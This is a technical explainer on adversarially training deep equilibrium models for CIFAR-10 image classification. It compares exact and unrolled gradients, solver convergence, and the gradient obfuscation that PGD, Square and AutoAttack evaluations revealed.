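# Adversarial training and trajectory regularization of deep equilibrium models

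## Fixed-point networks and adversarial training

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) is a neural network with a single learned layer. Its output comes from a fixed point, a state that the layer maps to itself, and a numerical routine called the solver searches for that state. Explicit networks, the usual kind, instead pass an input through a set number of layers, each with its own weights, and classify from the last layer's output. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019) introduced DEQs for language modelling, and they were applied to image classification a year later.

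Adversarial training is one of the most effective ways to make a classifier resist small, deliberate changes to its input. It generates attacks on the network during training and fits the network to the attacked inputs. The attacks follow gradients, which in an explicit network are computed by differentiating through it layer by layer. A DEQ's solver has no such chain of layers, and this difference explains much of what is distinctive about adversarially trained DEQs.

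### The fixed point and the solver

Suppose every layer of a deep network has the same weights, and every layer receives the original input x as well as the previous layer's output. The network then repeats one update,

$$z_{n+1} = f(z_n; x), \qquad z_0 = 0,$$

where z is the state and f holds the learned weights. Feeding in x at every step is essential. If x entered only through the starting state, an iteration that converged to a single point from everywhere would lose all trace of it. Bai and colleagues observed that in certain sequence models of this kind each extra layer changed the state less than the one before, and they took the process to its limit: a state z* with z* = f(z*; x), the output of an infinitely deep network with one layer's worth of weights. They offered the convergence as a hypothesis with empirical support and did not prove it for layers in general.

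One could find z* by applying f over and over, but a root-finder usually gets there faster. Write g(z; x) = f(z; x) − z, which is zero exactly at a fixed point. Broyden's method, the solver that Bai and colleagues used, updates the state by

$$z_{n+1} = z_n - \alpha B_n\, g(z_n; x),$$

where α is a step size and B_n is a running estimate of the inverse Jacobian of g (the Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives with respect to z). The solver builds that estimate from the changes in z and g that it has already computed. It starts from B_0 = −I, so with α = 1 the first step is a plain application of f, and the later steps extrapolate. The solver stops when g falls below a tolerance or when it reaches a cap on iterations. In the second case the model returns whatever state it has, fixed point or not. The cap matters more as training goes on: Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021), in *Stabilizing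 Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, noted that a DEQ at the end of training can need over three times as many iterations to reach the same tolerance as it did earlier.

The design was attractive because it saves memory during training. Backpropagation through an explicit network stores the activations of every layer. For a DEQ, the implicit function theorem gives the gradient from z*, x and f alone, however many iterations the solver took, so training memory stays constant in the effective depth. In the 2019 language experiments, this reduced training memory by up to 88%. However, Broyden's method has to store its own updates, both in training and at inference. The gradient is also correct only if the solver has reached the fixed point, which is why *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) describes gradient calculation through DEQs as approximate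 and connects it with unstable training.

Image tasks need features at several resolutions, so *Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Koltun and Kolter, 2020) uses a state made of several tensors, one per resolution. Each application of f passes every tensor through its own shallow residual block, and a fusion step then resamples each result to every other resolution and sums them. The image enters only the highest-resolution block and all the tensors start at zero, so the coarser ones hold no information about the image until the fusion step. The solver finds a joint equilibrium for all the tensors, storing only the latest few Broyden updates because the full set would be too large for images. For classification, a classifier can predict the label from the lowest-resolution tensor. The multiscale DEQ reached 77.5% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, higher than ResNet-101, an explicit network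 with a similar number of parameters.

At least two research groups have adversarially trained versions of this model on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. In their NeurIPS 2022 paper *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) trained two versions with four resolutions each. DEQ-Large has about 10 million parameters, to match the explicit ResNet-18, and DEQ-XL has 48 million, to match WideResNet-34-10.

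### When there is no fixed point

A deep equilibrium model may not have a fixed point for every input. Take a layer whose state is one number, f(z; x) = max(0, 2z + x). At x = 1, no z satisfies z = f(z; x), and repeatedly applying f from z = 0 gives 1, 3, 7 and so on, growing without bound. At x = −1, there are two solutions, 0 and 1. The weights are the same in both cases, so a network can have a fixed point for a clean image and none for a perturbed one.

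Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, pointed out that a DEQ's solution may not exist or be unique, which can leave its output ill-defined. They proposed the monotone DEQ, which restricts the weights so that every input has exactly one fixed point. Much of the robustness literature concerns restricted models like this. The prior work listed in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) is mostly about certifying that no small perturbation can change a prediction, except for two empirical papers by Yang and colleagues. General DEQs have no such guarantee, and according to Yang and colleagues, it is unknown in advance whether the solver will still converge when the input is perturbed.

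Large DEQs do somewhat better in practice than the one-number example suggests, because they normalize the layer's output to constrain its range. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous layer with bounded output has at least one fixed point, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this point is unique or provide a way to find it. Bai and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of finding it with the curve of a function f crossing the diagonal. Repeatedly applying f converges if the slope at the crossing is below 1 in absolute value, but may diverge or oscillate if the slope is steeper, even though the fixed point exists and a root-finder could reach it.

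### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input that the network misclassifies even though it is very close to one the network classifies correctly. For CIFAR-10, "very close" usually means that no colour value of any pixel changes by more than a limit ε, so the perturbation δ satisfies ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A limit of ε = 8/255 therefore lets an attacker change each value independently by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit.

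Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the field both its standard attack and its standard defence. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

L is the loss, θ the weights and y the true label. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies the projection Π, which clips each value to within ε of the original. Yang and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 to generate their training examples. Ten such steps could change a pixel value by up to 20/255, but the projection limits the change to 8/255.

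PGD adversarial training puts that attack inside the training loop. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

For each batch, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and an ordinary weight update then reduces the loss on the perturbed images. If PGD found the exact maximum, a small loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation could produce a larger one. Mądry and colleagues defended the approximation by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and finding that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that an attack relying on gradients alone would not find much better maxima. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack in their tests. The conjecture assumes that the attack uses a correct gradient, which is in doubt for a DEQ.

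TRADES, the other common training method, treats accuracy and robustness as separate terms. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into the ordinary error on clean inputs and a boundary error, the share of correctly classified inputs that lie within ε of the decision boundary. A toy case of theirs shows how far the two can pull apart. Let the label alternate between intervals of width ε along a line. The classifier that follows the labels perfectly has no clean error and 100% error under attack, because every point lies within reach of the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% error on both counts. For many classes the TRADES objective, in the form that Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) use in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and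 Accuracy*, comes to

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)\Big],$$

where p_θ(x) is the network's probability for each class and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The true label appears only in the first term. The second penalizes any change in the prediction, right or wrong, and a larger β buys robustness at the expense of clean accuracy.

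Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a better attack might have succeeded where the chosen one failed. Researchers usually reduce this risk with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines four attacks with no settings to tune: two versions of PGD that use different losses and adapt their own step size, a third gradient-based method (FAB), and the Square attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. AutoAttack uses varied attacks because those with similar overall success often break different images, and for some classifiers one of the four fails badly while another works.

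Unlike the other attacks, the Square attack uses no gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a random search in which the attacker changes a randomly placed square patch of the image, queries the network for its class scores, and keeps the change if it helps. The perturbation stays roughly at the edge of the allowed set throughout. Because this search uses less information than PGD, it should ordinarily do worse against a network whose gradients are sound. If it does better, there is reason to suspect gradient obfuscation, meaning that the network appears robust because the gradient-based attack receives a poor gradient. The Square attack is an especially useful check for a DEQ, whose gradients depend on a solver.

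### Does an attracting fixed point make a DEQ robust?

Without special training, DEQs have proved vulnerable to attack in experiments, although there is reason to expect them to resist it. A DEQ's output is a fixed point that attracts nearby states, so a small perturbation should die away as the solver runs. Yang and colleagues describe both this expectation and the contrary results, and *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?* (Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues, 2024) repeats both. The reason the expectation fails can be seen in a DEQ small enough to solve by hand.

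Let the state and the input each be one number, and let the layer be f(z; x) = az + bx. Setting z* = az* + bx gives

$$z^* = \frac{bx}{1-a}, \qquad z_n - z^* = a^n (z_0 - z^*).$$

The fixed point exists whenever a ≠ 1, and repeatedly applying the layer converges to it whenever |a| < 1. With a = 0.9 and b = 1, the fixed point is 10x. If a perturbation moves the state off this point while x stays the same, the displacement shrinks by a tenth at every step, and less than a tenth of it remains after 22 steps.

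An attacker, however, changes the input x. If the state has settled at 10 with x = 1 and the attacker raises x to 1.03, the next states are 10.03, 10.057 and 10.081, and they keep rising toward 10.3. Because the layer receives the altered input at every step, the change in the state accumulates to 0.03 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.3, ten times the change in the input. The state does not return to 10 because the fixed point that attracts it is now 10.3.

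How strongly a fixed point attracts also turns out to be a poor guide to how far an input change will move it:

| a | b | State disturbance left after 10 steps | Shift of z* per unit change in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% | 10 |
| −0.9 | 1 | 35% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.1% | 40 |
| 2 | 1 | grows 1,024-fold | −1 |

The first two rows have the same rate of attraction, but their sensitivity to the input differs by a factor of 19. In the last row the fixed point repels, but it is less sensitive to the input than in three of the four attracting cases. Broyden's method still finds this fixed point, because with a step size of 1 it reaches the fixed point of any such linear layer in two steps, whether or not the point attracts.

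The argument can fail at several points, some more damaging than others. It assumes that the model returns a fixed point, which a general DEQ with a capped solver may not do. It also assumes that the fixed point attracts, which a root-finder does not require. Better training or a restricted layer might repair these defects. The more serious problem is that returning to z* after a disturbance of the state does not imply returning to z* after a change of the input, even when the earlier steps hold. Yang and colleagues come close to saying so when they explain why later states can be more distorted than earlier ones. They attribute the error in each state both to the error in the previous state and to the layer itself, which the perturbed input has altered.

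With many dimensions, matrices replace a and b. A small input change δ moves the fixed point by approximately (I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹(∂f/∂x)δ, and the strength of attraction can be an even worse guide to sensitivity than in one dimension. For example, suppose the state has two components, and the layer sets the first to its input plus 100 times the second, and the second to its input alone. The attraction is very strong, since any disturbance of the state vanishes after two applications of the layer, but a change in the second input shifts the first component of the fixed point by 100 times that change.

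Amplification does not by itself show that a DEQ is less robust, because a shift in z* matters only relative to the distance from z* to the nearest decision boundary, and the classifier applied to z* can rescale both. The scalar DEQ with a = 0.9 and b = 1 computes 10x, as does an explicit layer with a weight of 10, so with the same classifier on top, the two have the same adversarial examples. Robustness depends on the function from input to class, and an attractor inside the computation constrains that function only if something also bounds how far the attractor moves with the input.

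### What happened when researchers attacked normally trained DEQs

Gurumurthy, Bai and colleagues (2021) reported evidence on this before the NeurIPS paper, in *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks*. Their multiscale DEQ, trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, classified 78.47% of clean images correctly and 2.38% under PGD. They limited the total Euclidean size of the perturbation to 1 instead of capping each pixel, so the PGD figure is not directly comparable with results at 8/255. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, a model trained the same way still had 80.1% accuracy under the attack. A normally trained DEQ can therefore look fairly robust on an easy task, which is a reason to discount claims that rest on MNIST alone.

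Yang and colleagues then ran the check on a stronger model, DEQ-Large, which they trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. They classified from each of the solver's eight states. Clean accuracy rose from 38.81% at the first state to 82.62% at the second and 92.53% at the last. Under 10-step PGD, accuracy was 2.00% at the first state and 0% at every later state.

The 0% accuracy under attack depends on which gradient the attacker uses. Yang and colleagues obtained it by backpropagating through a few extra applications of the layer after the solver stops. When they instead used PGD to attack the final state, with a gradient estimate computed alongside the solver's iterations, the model still classified 8.90% of images correctly. Robustness should be measured by the strongest attack, so 0% is the figure to use, but the gap is an early sign that a DEQ's apparent robustness can vary with how the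 attacker differentiates it. Yang and colleagues reported no error bars, but these would matter little for a drop of 92 points.

This result refutes the claim that DEQs are robust by default, but it is less decisive about why they are not. Clean accuracy had nearly levelled off by the eighth state, which is consistent with a solver close to convergence. However, accuracy is only an indirect sign of convergence, and the experiment did not test whether the fixed point was attracting. On this evidence alone, the collapse could reflect a missing attractor. The scalar layer shows that a better attractor would not by itself have been enough for robustness.

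Energy-based models, a related kind of network, provide some evidence on the other side. Feedback connections between their layers let the state settle into a minimum of an energy function, and Mansingh and colleagues hypothesized that the resulting attractors would make the models robust. On CIFAR-10, averaged over four kinds of attack at all the strengths they tried, their model scored 0.58 without adversarial training. A conventional convolutional network scored 0.43 without adversarial training and 0.60 or 0.61 with it, depending on the perturbation size used in training. The energy-based model's gain over the conventional network without adversarial training is sizeable and came without a loss of clean accuracy. But the two models also differ in their feedback connections and learning rule, so the comparison does not show that the attractors caused the gain, and averaging over weak and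 strong attacks makes a model look more robust than it is in the worst case. Under PGD, the adversarially trained networks still scored higher than the energy-based model.

Yang and colleagues also concluded that adversarial training for DEQs should still exploit the attractor, and they suggested explicitly encouraging a form of feedback control of the state during training.

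## Exact and unrolled gradients in adversarial training

Adversarial training of a DEQ needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which PGD uses to build a perturbation, and with respect to the weights, which the optimizer uses to train the model. Researchers compute these gradients either exactly, by differentiating the fixed-point equation, or by unrolling, which means applying the layer a few more times after the solver stops and backpropagating through those steps. Both methods work in standard training. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a short solver run, however, the unrolled gradient produced a moderately robust model, while the exact gradient produced one that a gradient-free attack broke almost completely.

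### The exact gradient

Suppose the solver has reached z*, so that z* = f(z*; x). When x changes slightly, z* moves so that the equation keeps holding. Write J for the Jacobian ∂f/∂z at z*. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

$$\frac{dz^*}{dx} = J\,\frac{dz^*}{dx} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dz^*}{dx} = (I-J)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

The loss L depends on x only through z*, so the chain rule gives its gradient:

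$$\nabla_x L = \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} u^*, \qquad u^* = (I-J^\top)^{-1}\,\nabla_z L.$$

The gradient for the layer's weights θ has the same form, with ∂f/∂θ in place of ∂f/∂x and the same vector u*.

Inverting the matrix directly is out of the question. J has one row and one column for every number in the state, and Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Implicit Models*, note that it can exceed a million by a million. However, u* also satisfies

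$$u = J^\top u + \nabla_z L,$$

which is a linear fixed-point problem, so a second run of Broyden's method can solve it. Each iteration needs only the product of Jᵀ with a vector, and automatic differentiation supplies that product without ever writing J out. According to Geng and colleagues, earlier models used over 30 Broyden iterations for each backward pass.

The simplest way to solve for u is to start from zero and substitute repeatedly, which adds up the terms ∇L, Jᵀ∇L, (Jᵀ)²∇L and so on. The sum converges if the spectral radius of J, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. Bai and colleagues point out that the spectral radius also governs the forward pass, where it plays the role that the slope at the fixed point plays in one dimension. A layer with a large spectral radius is therefore likely to cause trouble in both the forward and backward passes.

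The gradient is exact only if the forward solver reaches z* and the backward solver reaches u*. Both solvers have a cap on iterations, and a label such as 8/7 below means 8 forward and 7 backward iterations. The scalar layer f(z; x) = az + bx shows what happens when either solver stops before reaching its solution. With a = 0.9, seven backward substitutions give a gradient with the right sign but only 52% of the correct size.

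Stopping the forward solver early can do more damage. With a = 2 and b = 1, the fixed point is −x and the formula gives a gradient of −1. If the model instead starts from zero and applies the layer eight times, it returns 255x. The gradient of that output is 255, which has the opposite sign, so an attacker using the formula would move x in the direction that lowers the loss. Broyden's method would find the fixed point of this linear layer, but it isn't guaranteed to find one for the nonlinear layer of an image classifier.

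### How a gradient error spreads through training

Each batch of 10-step PGD adversarial training takes eleven forward solves and eleven gradients. Ten of each build the perturbation, and the last pair updates the weights. Since the input gradient and the weight gradient share the vector u*, an error in u* affects both.

An error in the input gradient weakens the perturbations, so the model trains on images that are easier than the perturbation limit allows. An error in the weight gradient can push the layer away from convergence, which makes the next batch's gradients even less accurate. These errors are hard to detect from the training loss, because a low loss on the perturbed images can mean either that the model resists perturbation or that PGD failed to find a harmful one.

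Yang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest development-set accuracy under final-state PGD, which in their setup takes its gradient only at the solver's last state. They computed this gradient the same way as in training, so the choice of gradient also affected which model they kept. If the gradient is misleading, this rule favours the checkpoint where it misleads PGD the most.

### The unrolled gradient

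Geng and colleagues questioned whether training needs the exact gradient at all. They objected to its cost and also to the inverse: when I − J is close to singular, small numerical errors in the solve can become large errors in the gradient. Their substitute starts from z_N, the state that the solver returns, and treats it as a constant. It then applies the layer k more times with a damping factor λ between 0 and 1:

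$$\hat z_t = (1-\lambda)\,\hat z_{t-1} + \lambda f(\hat z_{t-1}; x), \qquad \hat z_0 = z_N, \quad t = 1,\dots,k.$$

Damping does not change the fixed points, since any state satisfying ẑ = (1 − λ)ẑ + λf(ẑ; x) also satisfies ẑ = f(ẑ; x). During training, the classifier takes ẑ_k as input, and ordinary backpropagation runs through the k steps. Geng and colleagues call the resulting gradient a phantom gradient.

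Suppose z_N is exactly z*, so that every step has the same Jacobian. One damped step multiplies a change in the state by B = (1 − λ)I + λJ and adds λ ∂f/∂x for a change in the input. The input enters at every step, and each contribution passes through all the steps that remain, which gives

$$\frac{d\hat z_k}{dx} = \lambda\,(I + B + \dots + B^{k-1})\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = (I - B^k)\,(I-J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

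The second equality follows from summing the geometric series and using I − B = λ(I − J). The unrolled derivative is therefore the exact derivative multiplied by I − Bᵏ, and it approaches the exact one as k grows if the spectral radius of B is below 1.

In the scalar layer, the extra factor is 1 − (1 − λ(1 − a))ᵏ. The table gives both gradients for b = 1 and k = 5, and the unrolled gradient as a share of the exact one.

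| a | Exact gradient | Unrolled, λ = 0.5 | Unrolled, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.53 (76%) | 1.94 (97%) |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.26 (23%) | 4.10 (41%) |
| −0.9 | 0.53 | 0.53 (100%) | 0.84 (159%) |
| −2 | 0.33 | 0.34 (103%) | 11 (3,300%) |
| 2 | −1 | 6.59 (wrong sign) | 31 (wrong sign) |

Damping makes the unrolled gradient usable when a is strongly negative, where undamped steps overshoot, but less accurate when a is close to 1, where convergence is already slow. At a = 2, if a root-finder has reached the repelling fixed point, the unrolled gradient has the wrong sign however many steps are unrolled. But if the model has applied the layer eight times and returned 255x, the unrolled gradient has the right sign and the exact formula has the wrong one. The exact formula differentiates a fixed point that the solver may not have found, while unrolling differentiates the last k steps of the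 computation, whatever state they started from.

When the state is a single number, shrinking the gradient to 23% of its true size does not affect PGD, which uses only the sign. When the state has many dimensions, the shrinkage can also change the gradient's direction. Suppose the state has two independent components, with a = 0.5 and a = 0.9, and the loss rises equally with both. Raising one pixel value raises the first component's input by 1 and lowers the second's by 0.4. The exact gradient for that pixel is 2 − 4 = −2, so PGD should lower it. The unrolled gradient with λ = 0.5 is 1.53 − 0.90, or about 0.6, so PGD raises it. The unrolled gradient understates the effect of the slowly converging component, which is also the component that moves furthest when its input changes.

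Geng and colleagues proved a condition under which the error is tolerable. Let A be the matrix that replaces the exact derivative of z* with respect to the weights, and let σ_min and σ_max be the smallest and largest singular values of ∂f/∂θ. In their notation, if

$$\Big\| A\,(I - J) - \frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\Big\| < \frac{\sigma_{\min}^2}{\sigma_{\max}},$$

then the approximate gradient has a positive inner product with the exact one, and a small enough step along it raises the loss. A large enough k satisfies the condition when the layer is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two states closer together. They also showed that stochastic gradient descent with such a gradient converges to roughly a stationary point, with an error that depends on the quality of the approximation.

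That is more reassuring for weight updates than for PGD, because PGD takes the sign of each component separately. For example, an exact gradient of (1, −9) and an estimate of (10, 1) have a positive inner product, but the sign step increases both inputs, which lowers the loss by 8 for every unit that each input moves.

In standard training, the approximation did little harm to image classifiers. Geng and colleagues compared the approximate and exact gradients while training a small multiscale DEQ with 170,000 parameters, and found that they pointed in broadly similar directions, although the agreement declined slightly. On CIFAR-10, a 10-million-parameter model trained with k = 5 and λ = 0.5 reached 95.0% accuracy, compared with 93.8% using the exact gradient. The approximation performed worse in language modelling. Without a separate penalty on the Jacobian, perplexity (lower is better)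 was 25.7 with unrolling and 24.0 with the exact gradient.

### Failure to converge with a short solver run

Yang and colleagues adversarially trained DEQ-Large with each gradient. For unrolling, they set k = 5 and λ = 0.5, the values that worked for Geng and colleagues on CIFAR-10, and they capped the solvers at 8/7. After 16,000 pretraining steps without adversarial examples, they trained for 150 epochs with batches of 96 images. They also penalized the size of the Jacobian, with a weight of 0.4, until epoch 90.

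The exact-trained model classified 78.24% of clean test images correctly, and its accuracy under attack depended enormously on the attacker's method:

| Attack on the exact-trained 8/7 model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.24% |
| PGD, exact gradient, 10 steps | 79.97% |
| PGD, exact gradient, 1,000 steps | 80.10% |
| PGD, unrolled gradient, 10 steps | 37.07% |
| PGD, unrolled gradient, 1,000 steps | 36.39% |
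| Square attack, no gradient | 5.95% |

The 79.97% cannot be the worst-case accuracy. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the best attack cannot exceed accuracy on clean images. Here PGD made the images slightly easier to classify, and using a hundred times as many steps did not make the attack stronger. With a sound gradient, a longer attack would normally lower accuracy at least a little.

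The Square attack reduced accuracy to 5.95%, so the model's true robust accuracy is no higher than that. PGD with a sound gradient should have lowered accuracy at least as far, so this is a clear case of gradient obfuscation. The unrolled gradient was also poor on this model, since it left accuracy 31 points above the Square result. Replacing the exact gradient with the unrolled one at test time therefore reveals the problem but understates it.

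The gradient was bad because the formula for the exact gradient applies only at a fixed point, and the solver had not reached one. Yang and colleagues put the solver's relative error, the size of f(z; x) − z divided by the size of f(z; x), above 0.75 at every state in their main text and above 1.0 in an appendix. The solver starts from z = 0, where the relative error is exactly 1, so on either figure it had made very little progress.

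A cap of eight iterations can be enough. In standard training with a Jacobian penalty, Bai and colleagues found that a multiscale DEQ of the same size converged well within six iterations and reached 93.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues largely followed the same recipe, so adversarial training is the most likely reason for the failure. They suggest that the conflict between robustness and accuracy makes training less stable and makes the solver need more iterations. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the mechanism.

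Bai and colleagues had already seen a similar breakdown without adversarial training. When they trained a language DEQ without a Jacobian penalty and capped the solver at 16 iterations, the spectral radius exploded early in training and predictions soon worsened. With a cap of 30 iterations, training remained stable. They attributed the breakdown to extremely noisy gradients. Adversarial training could cause the same breakdown sooner, because PGD searches for inputs the model handles badly, and the solver may have trouble converging on some of them. However, raising the Jacobian penalty to as much as eight times its usual weight did not restore convergence in the 8/7 adversarial runs.

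### Longer solver runs and unrolled training

Yang and colleagues fixed the failure in two separate ways, by giving the exact-trained model more iterations and by keeping the short run but training with unrolled gradients. The table shows accuracy in per cent at the final state, which is also the state attacked. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Training gradient | Solver caps | Clean | PGD, exact | PGD, unrolled | Square |
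|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 8/7 | 78.24 | 79.97 | 37.07 | 5.95 |
| Exact | 18/20 | 73.16 | 39.92 | 40.00 | 47.20 |
| Exact | 30/30 | 81.17 | 41.51 | 37.12 | – |
| Exact | 50/50 | 73.51 | 37.29 | 36.70 | – |
| Unrolled | 8/7 | 78.03 | 48.03 | 42.67 | 45.34 |

With caps of 18/20, the false robustness disappeared. The two versions of PGD gave results within a tenth of a point of each other, and both did more damage than the Square attack, as expected on a model with usable gradients. The relative error also fell, which confirms that the solver was approaching a fixed point. Further iterations did not make the model more robust, and clean accuracy rose and then fell.

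The unrolled-trained model converged with only eight solver iterations, and its relative error reached 0.04 after the five extra steps. Those steps supply a gradient and also bring the state closer to the fixed point, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference from the exact-trained model. In the scalar layer with a = 0.9, five damped steps remove only 23% of the remaining distance, so most of the improvement must come from what the layer learned.

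This unrolled-trained model had 42.67% accuracy under final-state PGD, against 39.92% for the best exact-trained model that converged. It also trained faster and had nearly five points more clean accuracy. Without error bars, a PGD gap of under three points could plausibly change with the random seed. PGD also overstates the unrolled-trained model's robustness, since AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 37.27%, and the comparison with exact training uses only PGD.

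The gap is larger in the comparison that Yang and colleagues emphasize. They tried several ways of reading a prediction from the solver's states, took the strongest attack on each, and kept the best result for each model. The unrolled-trained model scored 47.12% and the 50/50 exact-trained model scored 39.18%. However, the 50/50 model had the lowest robust accuracy of the three exact-trained models that converged, at least at the final state. The gap may therefore overstate the general advantage of unrolled training.

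Long solver runs also seem to have produced a somewhat flawed model. Further iterations should refine the answer, but in the 50/50 model, accuracy on clean images fell from 86.98% at an earlier state to 73.51% at the last state. In the unrolled-trained model, accuracy at the same two states differed by less than two points.

Attacks on the unrolled-trained model were weaker with the exact gradient, leaving 48.03% accuracy compared with 42.67% for the unrolled gradient. Yang and colleagues checked whether the backward solver had stopped too soon, but raising its cap from 7 to as many as 20 iterations lowered accuracy by only about one point. A more likely explanation is that this model's output is the state after the unrolled steps, so the unrolled gradient differentiates the steps that produce the prediction. For the 50/50 exact-trained model, accuracy under the two attacks differed by less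 than a point.

A DEQ that gave exact gradients without a long solver run would avoid much of this difficulty. McCallum and colleagues designed their reversible DEQ to do this with far fewer layer evaluations and no regularization, and they report gains in language modelling and image classification. Adversarial training would be a harder test of the design's stability.

### Does unrolling regularize the Jacobian?

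Yang and colleagues attribute the convergence of unrolled training to implicit Jacobian regularization, in which unrolled gradients restrain the layer's Jacobian as if the loss contained a penalty on it. They say Geng and colleagues already demonstrated this effect. But Geng and colleagues presented it only as an empirical observation, based on an estimated spectral radius that stayed near 1 during training, and listed it among the questions for future work.

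Their estimate was for the damped step B. With λ = 0.5 and real eigenvalues, B has a spectral radius of at most 1 whenever the eigenvalues of J lie between −3 and 1. A steady estimate near 1 therefore rules out large positive eigenvalues of J but not strongly negative ones, which would make undamped iteration diverge.

Geng and colleagues have better evidence from a variant of their method that evaluates the whole sum I + B + … + Bᵏ⁻¹ at the solver's last state, without taking further steps. In their experiments, the spectral radius surged and the gradients exploded with this variant, while ordinary unrolling stayed stable over a wider range of k. The two methods give identical gradients when the solver has found an exact fixed point, so any difference in their regularizing effect must come from cases where it has not.

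This suggests that the effect may arise because unrolled training amounts to training a short recurrent network from a rough starting state when the solver stops far from a fixed point. The loss falls when a few applications of the layer turn that state into a good prediction, which favours layers that settle quickly. DEQs are usually pretrained as ordinary recurrent networks before the solver is used, and Geng and colleagues argue that unrolling serves the same purpose automatically while the solver is still unreliable. In their small CIFAR-10 model, omitting pretraining reduced accuracy with the exact gradient from 85.0% to 82.3% and made results much more variable.

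Yang and colleagues traced the spectral radius during two adversarial training runs. In the unrolled run, it stayed below or around 1. In an exact 8/7 run, it rose far above 1 from about the 65th checkpoint onwards, even though the model still had over 60% accuracy under final-state PGD. But the runs also used different Jacobian penalty weights, 0.4 for the unrolled model and 3.2 for the exact one. This suggests that the exact run didn't fail from too little regularization, since it had the larger penalty. Timing also complicates the comparison. If the roughly 100 checkpoints in the trace are evenly spaced over 150 epochs, the 65th falls near epoch 97, soon after the standard schedule switches the penalty off.

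The original pair of 8/7 runs is better matched, because both used a penalty of 0.4. It shows that unrolled training can keep the solver converging where exact training cannot, but not that unrolling regularizes the Jacobian. A simpler explanation fits equally well: the exact gradient is wrong when the solver has not converged, and the resulting weight updates make the Jacobian grow. Under this explanation, unrolling only avoids that growth, and the explicit penalty regularizes the Jacobian. The 18/20 run favours this explanation, since it converged with exact gradients and the same penalty once the solver had more iterations. A decisive test would compare the spectral radius under both gradients, with equal penalties and enough iterations for both to converge, then remove the penalty from the unrolled run.

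In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) again trained DEQ-Large with eight solver iterations. The relative error at the last state had a similar distribution for clean and perturbed images, so the attacks did not succeed simply by preventing the solver from converging. But when they added weight decay of 0.0005, which is common in adversarial training of explicit networks, the loss became undefined after about 20 epochs. Adversarial training of DEQs is therefore still easy to destabilize, even if unrolling improves stability.

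### Training against the final state only

In the NeurIPS experiments, every training perturbation came from a gradient at the solver's final state. The exact gradient depends only on that state, and the unrolled gradient starts from it, so neither passes back through the solver's earlier states. Yang and colleagues used gradients at those earlier states to attack the trained models, but left their use in training to future work. Training therefore did not include intermediate-state attacks, some of which later proved stronger than attacks on the final state.

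The closest follow-up is the 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues, which computes the training loss at a randomly chosen state i instead of always using the last one:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{i}\,\big[L\big(h(\tilde z_i), y\big)\big].$$

Here h is the classifier, z̃_i is the state after i solver iterations on the perturbed image, and i is drawn uniformly from 1 to N. The average over i is inside the maximum, so the formula, taken literally, would also make the perturbations target intermediate states. However, the accompanying explanation covers only which states are used to compute the loss.

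The test results give little sign that this training specifically protected intermediate states. Under PGD adversarial training, the strongest intermediate-state PGD attack reduced accuracy by 1.10 points more than final-state PGD did, and the change increased this difference to 2.87 points. Under TRADES, the difference grew from 1.46 to 1.57 points. If training had prepared the model for intermediate-state attacks, the difference would probably have shrunk. This is only indirect evidence, because the change also affected how well the model resisted final-state attacks.

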